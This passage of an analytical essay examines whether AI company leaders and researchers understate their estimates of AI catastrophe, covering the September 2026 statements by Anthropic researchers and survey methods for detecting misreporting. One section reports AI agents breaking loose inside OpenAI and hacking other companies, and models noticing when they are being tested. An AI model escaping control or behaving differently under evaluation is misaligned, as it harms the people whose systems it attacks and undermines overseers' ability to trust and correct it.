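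His beliefs probably didn't change much in two weeks, so the setting better explains the difference. Part of the reason may be that other people had written the statement and he only had to agree to it. In the terms of the table above, he chose a different topic and then used mild words, but he didn't state a false number.

The change between the two hearings is harder to explain. The 2025 hearing was before a committee chaired by Ted Cruz, who opposed AI regulation. But OpenAI had already come out against SB 1047 in 2024, so Altman was not simply adapting to his audience. Two more years of seeing ChatGPT mostly do what people asked may have reassured him. OpenAI also had much more to lose from regulation. The two testimonies conflict about licensing, and a person can change their mind about that without changing their p(doom). Even the remarks of 2015 and November 2023 are compatible, since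 a threat can be the greatest one we face and still probably not kill us.

If Altman was misreporting his beliefs, we also can't tell when. Some observers think executives were franker before their companies had investors and regulators to worry about. Others suspect that Altman exaggerated the danger early on to win support for OpenAI, then played it down once that became more profitable. One problem with the theory that alarm is good marketing, as a general account of the industry, is that at the end of 2024 Elon Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who explicitly said AI could threaten humanity's existence.

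Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, changed his emphasis more than his stated probability. In October 2023 he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. A year later he published a long essay on how good the future could be, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The outcomes are too loosely defined to compare the two estimates closely, but someone who read only the essay might have thought he had become far less worried.

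Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, seems to have been as unworried in private as he was in public. In a 2016 interview he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he had invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

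## The September 2026 statements by Anthropic researchers

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that many senior people were more frightened than they admitted to the press. Soares and the founders of Conjecture had made similar accusations, but Coxon was describing what he had heard inside the companies. Colleagues still at Anthropic backed him the same night.

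### Who said what

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes the first three statements in the table below. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark to CNN. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports Nanda's estimate.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Probability |
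|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | None |
| The same night | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Coxon is correct, and Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | ">10% within the next decade" |
| The same night | Samuel Marks, Anthropic | AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years | None |
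| By 10 September | Paul Christiano, newly on OpenAI's board | We will permanently lose control of superintelligence if we build it without better alignment, and most people could then die | None |
| 13 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | He agrees with Coxon much more than he disagrees | None |
| 29 September | Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | The chance of extinction is "ridiculously high" | At least 10% |

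Only Hubinger and Nanda gave a number. Nanda's is more clearly a new disclosure, because he had once declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). Axios compared Hubinger's figure with older ones from Hinton, Musk and Amodei but cited no earlier estimate by Hubinger. He may have given one in a forum comment or a talk. Christiano and Amodei had both published probabilities before, and neither gave a new one with these remarks.

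Both new numbers are lower bounds. Someone who privately puts the probability at 40% can truthfully write "more than 10%", so even Hubinger may have understated his view. A lower bound also requires less confidence than a precise estimate, which may be why Nanda was now willing to give one.

The three Anthropic researchers agreed less closely than their posts suggest. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger's was ten years away. Assuming a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance over ten years is about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Marks included outcomes other than extinction. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks what could possibly be similarly bad.

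### Whether insiders soften what they say

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". This is a mild allegation of falsification towards lower estimates, since he described careful wording and didn't accuse anyone of giving a false number. Private fear also doesn't show that a person's private estimate is higher than their public one. A researcher who believes the probability is 10% might say so calmly to a journalist and with dread to a friend.

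The best support comes from journalists. Axios had been talking to dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI for months, and reported that they sounded increasingly "spooked". This evidence doesn't depend on Coxon, though people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that "it's on me and the rest of the field to be direct", which implies he thinks the field could have been more direct.

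Irving took part in a collection of video testimonials by Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit. Current and former employees in the project said AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If so, employees have a reason to sound less worried than they are, though they may not act on it.

Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's account only in part. He confirmed that people at Anthropic fear extinction, but not that they hide it. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate", which could refer to almost any part of it.

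Some evidence also counts against the claim. A year earlier, Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a scary phase that would be hard to control. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky and that he favoured slowing down. These people may have been even more frightened in private, but they were not presenting AI as safe.

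Coxon also qualified his claim that the people building AI earnestly fear for everyone's lives. Nolan quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the danger, but he had been there for only four months by his own account, and for as little as six weeks according to critics. He would have had little time to learn how his most senior colleagues talked in private. He also named none of them in his claim, so nobody can compare their private remarks with their interviews.

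*Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) summarises a BBC report in which staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind called the warnings vague. This counts against the idea that everyone in the industry privately agrees with Coxon, though someone can find a warning vague and still share the fear behind it.

Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, any softening matters more, because senior people give most of the interviews. Seniority made little difference among the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, so the pattern may be particular to AI companies. Senior staff may know more about unreleased models, and that evidence may have changed their minds. They may also have joined when the problem attracted mostly people who were already worried. Or junior staff may be just as concerned but less willing to say so, in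 which case Marks was observing the effect of reputational pressure on them.

### Why several people spoke at once

Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal a hidden view once they see others do so. paddo agreed, pointing out that people still at the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations. The order of events resembles the threshold model, in which each person speaks only after enough others have. Coxon was leaving the industry, so he had less to lose by going first. Hubinger and Marks followed the same night, and two members of OpenAI's safety staff also said, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down. Coxon had urged other researchers to "take this moment to call for different conditions", an attempt to lower their thresholds.

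But the model only applies to people who had been holding back their views, and Christiano and Amodei had not. Goedecke notes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that AI researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s. More than a thousand employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Any cascade of p(doom) estimates that began on 8 September was small, because at most two people in the table were disclosing a number for the first time. Nanda's video also came out as part of a collection, so he may have recorded it before he saw Hubinger's post.

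Hubinger and Marks may have replied quickly because Coxon had made a public claim about what people at Anthropic believed, and readers wanted to know whether it was true. This explanation is simpler than a reputational cascade because it doesn't require that they had been afraid to speak the day before.

New evidence is a strong rival explanation for their alarm. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, which OpenAI disclosed at the end of that month. In August METR, the independent evaluator, found that the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Anthropic had a similar incident, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according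 to PBS. Marks cited such break-ins in his thread. Coxon told an interviewer that models now routinely notice when somebody is testing them.

Christiano also seems to consider the risk of AI takeover more urgent than he used to. In 2023 he put the chance of it at 22%, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

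These incidents explain why researchers might have been more worried in September than in April, but not why three people at one company posted on the same night, about two weeks after METR's report. Hubinger didn't say whether his estimate had risen. If it had been 10% for years, the incidents may have affected his willingness to state it but not the estimate itself.

Sceptics suspected coordination. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting him, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. As paddo says, this looks like an ordinary press embargo. The timing shows that Coxon planned his announcement, but not that he planned his colleagues' replies. Anthropic's official response was a bland statement about its strong safeguards, and Marks said he was not speaking for the company, which is some evidence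 against Anthropic having arranged the warnings. Palisade's videos were openly coordinated and, like *Pacing the Frontier*, meant that nobody had to go first.

The main change was the size of the audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views within days, with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg suggests the public was readier to listen because many people had turned against AI over data centres. In one recent poll, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, likewise suggests the year's incidents and scientific breakthroughs had made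 people more receptive than they were to earlier warnings.

Lichtenberg also applies Kuran and Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Any such cascade would have occurred among the people reading and sharing the posts, and it could have occurred even if every researcher had spoken freely and from personal conviction. paddo instead argues that the thread spread because Hubinger and others confirmed it. Both explanations may be true, since a journalist has more reason to report a resignation when the company's own head of alignment science agrees with the person resigning.

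On balance, the evidence fits researchers who had long held these views, had become more anxious over the summer, and were answering a colleague when the public happened to be paying attention. Some of them may have been waiting for others to speak first, but showing that would require their own accounts of why they had kept quiet, or anonymous estimates from before September.

### What speaking cost

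Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Leaving early was a costly signal, because someone who only wanted to profit from publicity would have waited until November.

The sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about the danger or had judged his colleagues' private views correctly. He also still had a financial interest, since he held shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own public offering. He could benefit if frightening claims raise the value of the whole industry, but would probably lose money if they lead to the temporary ban on improving AI that he suggested.

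Hubinger and Marks made no such sacrifice, and critics attributed their posts to Anthropic's commercial interests. The company had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible communications mistake or calculated "fear marketing". According to the marketing theory, telling investors that a product could end the world persuades them that it is extremely powerful, and may also bring in regulation that small competitors can't afford.

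The content of the posts doesn't fit the suspicion well, although the timing makes it reasonable. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, which seems an unlikely way to attract shareholders. Nanda, who works at a rival company, gave much the same number. The charge also doesn't account for the similar estimates that people published long before Anthropic had any shares to sell. According to Reuters, the company intended to warn investors in its offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence either way, because companies have legal reasons to disclose as many risks as they can.

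A company can benefit from a warning even if the warning is sincere. If marketing were the main motive, we would expect Anthropic's researchers to give fewer warnings after the sale, which took place on 19 November according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). It is too early to tell whether they have.

The reputational risk depended on the audience. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety, so a researcher there probably risked little with colleagues by saying "more than 10%" and might have looked complacent by saying 1%. Outside the company, the same number drew ridicule and accusations of greed. We therefore can't tell from Hubinger's post whether pressure had been moving his stated estimate, or in which direction.

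### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives each person's account of the reasons for the dismissals.

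Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

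In a letter published on 8 October, the dismissed researchers denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest model, and said that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details, so outsiders can't judge which side is right.

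The dispute was about confidential information and outside evaluators, and none of the three said that OpenAI had punished them for stating a probability of catastrophe. It is still relevant to stated p(doom), because people decide whether to speak based on what they think will happen to them. Employees who believe that OpenAI punished candour will be more cautious, even if the company is telling the truth. In the example of ten researchers with different thresholds, making one person slightly more reluctant was enough to silence nine.

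Staff at the two companies had now received very different signals. Amodei had publicly agreed with most of what Coxon said, while OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. If Anthropic's employees later publish more and higher estimates than OpenAI's, that won't necessarily mean they are more worried. The dismissals can't explain what people said or left unsaid in early September, because they came afterwards.

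### How outsiders heard "10%"

Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Bryan Cantrill, a computer engineer, wrote that by Hubinger's estimate, a newborn has a more than 10% chance of dying because of AI before reaching middle school.

Both comparisons are fair as arithmetic, and a listener who finds the risk intolerable has understood the claim. But people would expect Boeing's estimate to rest on engineering tests and accident records, whereas Hubinger was giving a personal judgement about something that has never happened.

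The number also changed as people repeated it. The day after the posts, Axios described researchers as admitting a "non-zero chance" of extinction, a phrase that would cover even a chance of one in a billion. *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026) attributed the 10% to Coxon, who had given no number, and said that Hubinger had agreed with it. Its readers would think that two Anthropic researchers had offered the same estimate, when only Hubinger had.

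Cantrill's main objection was that experts were spreading fear. He said that as a student he had pranked a room full of people by telling them a virus was attacking their computers. They panicked, some lost their work, and many refused to believe him when he admitted the truth. He argued that the public has to trust specialists, so specialists must be especially careful when they raise an alarm. He thought Coxon had probably caught his fear from somebody else, and that "the sheer number of frightened experts becomes its own kind of evidence".

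This describes an informational cascade well, but Cantrill offered no evidence that one had produced Coxon's beliefs, and Coxon had pointed to things he saw at work. The prank is also an imperfect comparison, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger and Coxon appear to believe what they say. Cantrill also objected to the claim itself, arguing that intelligence alone can't do much in the physical world, where machines depend on systems that people have built and control. This argument is about the size of the risk, and it could be right whether or not researchers influence one another.

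Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, interpreted the posts as a threat. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he compared the researchers to people who announce that they are building a weapon of mass destruction, probably can't keep it from going off, and don't intend to stop. He thought the real danger came from one narrow kind of system, an AI agent that has hacking tools and few restrictions and runs for days without supervision. He argued that companies could stop developing such agents with almost no loss of revenue, and that they continued because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence.

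Newport was guessing at what Hubinger meant. Hubinger had referred to aligning superintelligence, a worry about future systems as well as the agents that caused that summer's incidents. The charge of indifference is also too simple. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would take the lead. Newport's readers may well find that a poor excuse. The higher a researcher's p(doom), the harder it is to explain why they still work at an AI company, which gives employees a reason to state a low one.

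Gold objected to the percentage more than to the warning. He pointed out that during the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations and compare earlier outbreaks, but nobody has comparable data on extinction from AI. He also noted that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019 and that Coxon, too, had less than a decade of professional experience. He urged employees of AI companies to explain what could go wrong without giving a probability.

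Coxon gave no number, and critics complained that his warning was vague. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", and a reporter for Fortune (2026) said that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. If Hubinger had written only that AI could kill everyone, readers could not have known whether he meant one chance in a thousand or nine in ten. Gold's criticism supports giving a range with reasons more than it supports giving no number.

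The anger at Hubinger may also affect what other researchers say. Someone who privately puts the risk at 15% has now seen a colleague's number make headlines for days, and seen critics call that colleague greedy, irresponsible or deranged. Politicians also responded. Ted Cruz, who had opposed AI regulation, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. This might persuade researchers who want governments to act that stating a number is worth the abuse, though those who mainly want to avoid controversy would probably keep theirs private.

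## How to measure a gap between private and stated estimates

Researchers who saw the reaction to Hubinger's post may now be withholding their own estimates or rounding them down, and a well-designed survey could find out whether they are. The usual approach has been to compare anonymous averages with other people's published estimates. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* did this and ranked Bensinger's 2021 result about fourth highest of roughly 15 estimates. But such rankings, like the comparison of the two 2021 surveys, are weak because they compare answers from different people.

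Survey researchers have developed better methods for studying subjects such as drug use and vote selling. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that applies them to p(doom) by randomly varying anonymity or disguising individual answers. In the nearest work, AI researchers are asked to predict one another's views.

### Assigning anonymity at random

In the simplest experiment, researchers ask everyone the same question and randomly choose whose answers will appear under their names. Respondents must know their group before they answer. Because the groups are random, their average private estimates should be about the same, so a large enough difference between their average answers shows the effect of attribution.

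How many people this takes depends on how much their estimates vary. If σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference we want to detect, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 2026 summit answers had a standard deviation of 24 points, so detecting a 10-point difference takes

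2 × 7.84 × 576 / 100 ≈ 90

people per group, or 92 after a small correction for having to estimate σ from the sample. A 5-point difference takes about 363 per group.

The specialist surveys were much smaller. If Bensinger had split his 44 respondents into two equal groups, he could have reliably detected only a gap of about 21 percentage points or more. The minimum is 18 points for the 59 summit answers and 16 for the 75 replies to Clarke's survey. AI Impacts, which already assigns different wordings at random, could detect a gap as small as about 2.5 points with the 2,778 respondents it had in 2023, even if their answers varied as much as those at the summit.

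Small surveys could still detect pressure that narrows the range of answers. Under the halfway rule, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation falls by half. If estimates roughly follow a bell curve, 20 people per group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 24 points to 12.

Asking each person for both an anonymous and an attributed estimate would reduce the number of participants needed. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, a survey would need about 20 people to detect a 10-point difference and about 75 to detect a 5-point one. But the organisers would have to link each person's two answers, which would make the anonymous one less anonymous. People may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

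Refusals can produce a gap even if everyone is honest. Suppose 100 people with a mean private estimate of 34% learn that their names will appear, and the 20 most worried, who average 70%, drop out. The mean of the rest is

(100 × 34 − 20 × 70) / 80 = 25%

which looks like nine points of misreporting. The organisers could ask everyone to accept publication before the coin toss, but that would leave out the people who most fear being named.

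Researchers would also have to choose an audience for the stated estimates. Colleagues and journalists may push estimates in opposite directions, so a study that names only one of these groups could miss the other's influence.

### Randomised response

Some people don't trust a promise of anonymity. Randomised response lets them answer without revealing their view even to the person running the survey. In *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) trace the method to 1965 and find that researchers have used it surprisingly little.

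*Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) sets out five versions, including one called forced response. Suppose the question is "Is your p(doom) above 25%?" Each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully if it lands heads and says yes if it lands tails. If π is the true share of people above 25% and λ is the share who say yes, then

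λ = 0.5π + 0.5, so π = 2λ − 1

In a randomized-response survey, each respondent privately flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 70% say yes, the estimated true share is 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 40%. Nobody else can tell whether a particular yes was a truthful answer or the result of the coin flip.

The coin also adds noise. With 100 respondents, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

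forced response: 2 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 9.2 points
direct question: √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 4.9 points

We would therefore need about 350 people to match the precision of asking 100 people directly. With 59 people, the standard error would be 12 points. To measure misreporting, we would also have to compare the result with direct answers from a separate group. With 100 people in each group, we would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 29 points.

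Forced response protects only people who say yes, because anyone who says no must be telling the truth. If yes means a high estimate, the method suits respondents who fear looking alarmist. Among colleagues who disapprove of low estimates, no is the embarrassing answer, and the question would have to be reworded so that yes means a low estimate.

The original 1965 design protects both answers. A spinner assigns each person either a statement or its opposite, and the person says whether the assigned one is true. If P is the probability of getting the original statement and φ is the share of people who say yes, *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017) gives

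φ = Pπ + (1 − P)(1 − π)
variance of the estimate = φ(1 − φ) / [n(2P − 1)²]

With P = 0.75, a true share of 40% and 100 respondents, the standard error is about 10 points. Moving P closer to 0.5 gives respondents more privacy but makes the estimate noisier, and at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information about the true share.

All these designs rely on people following the instructions. Someone who thinks p(doom) is 1% may not want to say yes just because a coin landed tails. If one in ten respondents to the forced-response question said no regardless of the coin, the share saying yes would fall from 70% to 63% and the estimate from 40% to 26%. The method also gives only the share of people whose p(doom) is above a threshold, so finding the average would take several questions.

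### List experiments

Political scientists more often use list experiments, which *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviews. A control group sees a list of harmless statements and reports how many are true of them, but not which ones. A second group sees the same list plus the sensitive item, such as "I think AI is more than 25% likely to cause an existential catastrophe". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive item is true.

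In a survey after Kenya's 2007 election, people in the control group counted an average of 1.73 campaign experiences from a list. The average was 1.96 when the list also included voting for a politician or party because that politician or party had given them money, which implies that about 23% had voted for this reason. Fewer people admitted this when asked directly. But when the extra item was only receiving money, the list and the direct question gave similar results. People seem to have been more willing to say that someone had tried to influence them than that the attempt had worked. This is a reason to doubt researchers' own accounts of how much colleagues have influenced their p(doom).

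The extra statements make list experiments very noisy. If half of N respondents see the longer list, the variance of the estimate is

[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

where V is the variance of the count of harmless items and C is its covariance with the sensitive answer. In past experiments V averaged 0.75 and C 0.025. For a true share of 40% and 100 respondents, that gives a standard error of

√[(0.24 + 3 + 0.1) / 99] ≈ 18 points

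and for 59 respondents it would be 24 points. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment is typically about 14 times as variable as a direct question. Even with 1,000 people, misreporting would have to exceed 16 points to give an 80% chance of detecting it. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive item on only one of them, halves the variance, but the safety community is still too small for the method to be much use.

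A list also reveals the answer of anyone for whom every statement is true. Organisers can avoid this by including some harmless experiences that are rare. The estimate will still be wrong if adding the sensitive statement changes how people count the others, although 160 of the 166 experiments that Blair and colleagues could check passed a test for this.

### Predicting peers' answers

Asking people what they think their colleagues will say detects pluralistic ignorance, but it doesn't directly measure whether anyone is misreporting. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) did this with researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. They greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods would solve most of the field's problems.

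The survey's organisers thought the answers mixed objective belief with signalling. They argued that signalling should affect people's own answers and their predictions of colleagues' answers equally, so comparing the two is still meaningful. The comparison works if respondents predict what colleagues will write on the form, but if they guess what colleagues privately think, a correct guess can look like a mistake. A p(doom) survey could avoid this problem by asking respondents to predict both the average anonymous estimate and the average attributed one. The difference would show how much misreporting people expect, though not how much there is.

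The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, uses such predictions to reward honesty. Respondents choose an answer and predict how common each answer will be. They then earn points if the answer they chose is more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose respondents predict on average that 15% of the group will put p(doom) above 50%, but 30% do. Each of the 30% scores ln(0.30 / 0.15) ≈ 0.69, and everyone else scores ln(0.70 / 0.85) ≈ −0.19. Accurate predictions earn points separately. The method assumes that people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do. If so, each person should expect their honest answer to be the one that others underestimate.

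Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such schemes and concluded that the evidence for them is sparse and weak. The truth serum needs a large group and a fixed set of answers. Respondents can earn more by colluding, and they rarely understand the scoring. In most tests, the organisers simply told people that honesty would earn them the most. Lehmann finds that this claim improves accuracy whether or not a real scoring scheme backs it, and calls the approach the "intimidation method". The claim may not be strictly true, since honesty is guaranteed to earn the most only if everyone else is honest too.

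Safety researchers might be hard to intimidate. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, the claim worked only on women and on people with little experience of such studies. Berg and colleagues surveyed alignment researchers, and about nine in ten were men. Many safety researchers would also want to know how the scoring worked.

### How much people misreport in other fields

Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases up to the end of 2017. These are their average results for several subjects, including some figures corrected in the paper's *Errata*.

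| Subject | Expected misreporting | Average found (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | 14.2 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Understated | 8 |
| Vote buying | Understated | 8.4 |
| Voting in elections | Overstated | 7, but possibly zero |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | None detected |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | None detected |

Misreporting was usually below 10 percentage points, but it varied a lot between studies of the same subject. List experiments are so noisy that a study could miss a few points of misreporting and detect none.

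Scientists may also hold back in anonymous surveys. Three researchers asked 2,155 American psychologists whether they had ever used various questionable research practices. They told some of the psychologists that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the Bayesian truth serum. In this group, 35% admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27% of the others. For stopping data collection early once they had the result they wanted, the shares were 22.5% and 15.6%. The incentive generally had more effect on practices that the people who admitted to them found harder to defend, although stopping early was an exception. By analogy, it might most affect the p(doom) answers of people whose estimates would embarrass them.

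The gaps can be much larger when honesty costs money. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while those who had to donate gave 44%. When the organisers told people they would earn more by answering honestly, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. But people may overstate their generosity because they misjudge themselves, so the whole gap can't be attributed to social pressure.

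Most of these figures are shares of people, which don't translate directly into changes in p(doom). Suppose 10% of researchers privately put p(doom) at 40% but publicly say 10%. The share of researchers above 25% would be 10 points lower in public than in private, a typical gap for the more sensitive subjects in the table. The mean p(doom) would be only 3 points lower, and detecting that would take about 1,000 people per group. Misreporting could therefore be as common among safety researchers as among people asked about selling their votes, and no survey of the safety community would be large enough to detect it from the mean.

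Blair and colleagues argue that respondents misreport in this way only if they have an audience in mind, believe it can work out their answer, think it prefers a particular answer, and expect a penalty for giving a different one. A p(doom) given under the respondent's name easily meets the first two conditions. The other two depend on the respondent, so a survey could ask people which estimate they think their colleagues would respect and what they would expect to happen if they gave another. Researchers could then check whether named answers move in the direction each person expects to be rewarded.

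### Separating pressure from deference

Anonymity removes the second of those conditions, but people still know what their colleagues think. Someone whose own reasoning points to 40% may sincerely settle on 30% because people they trust say 20%, and will then write 30% even on an anonymous form.

Some effective altruists distinguish an independent impression from an all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what someone would believe if they gave no weight to other people's opinions, though it can draw on those people's arguments. An all-things-considered view also takes their opinions into account. Hinton's higher figure is roughly his independent impression, and his lower figure is roughly his all-things-considered view.

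Asking for both numbers and varying anonymity in the same experiment would help distinguish deference from pressure. The table shows what this researcher would say if deference, pressure or both moved each estimate halfway to the colleagues' 20%.

| What influences the researcher | Independent, anonymous (%) | All things considered, anonymous (%) | Independent, attributed (%) | All things considered, attributed (%) |
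|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Pressure | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 40 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

A survey that asked only for attributed, all-things-considered views would get 30% in both of the first two rows.

People may find it hard to separate their independent estimate from their all-things-considered one, which also takes account of other people's views. A contributor to *Broad Timelines*, a forum discussion of AI forecasts, has this difficulty because their views come from talking to many people. The contributor usually states probabilities closer to their independent view, so that others don't defer to opinions that already rest on deference. Someone who does this in public but gives an all-things-considered estimate in private will show a gap that isn't caused by fear or a wish for approval. Organisers who don't specify which estimate they want could mistake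 this gap for falsification.

People answering under their own names might also exaggerate how far their independent impressions differ from their colleagues' views, out of pride in thinking for themselves.

Anonymity doesn't remove the wish to influence policy either. Lehmann notes that truth-telling schemes assume respondents don't care what happens to their answers, but a political adviser usually does. A researcher who wants stricter regulation could raise an anonymous estimate to try to alarm legislators with the published average, and one who fears a panic could lower it. Comparing anonymous with attributed answers wouldn't reveal this, because both groups have the same motive. To detect it, the organisers could tell a random half of respondents that they will publish their average and the other half that they will use theirs only to test the questionnaire, provided that they keep both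 promises.
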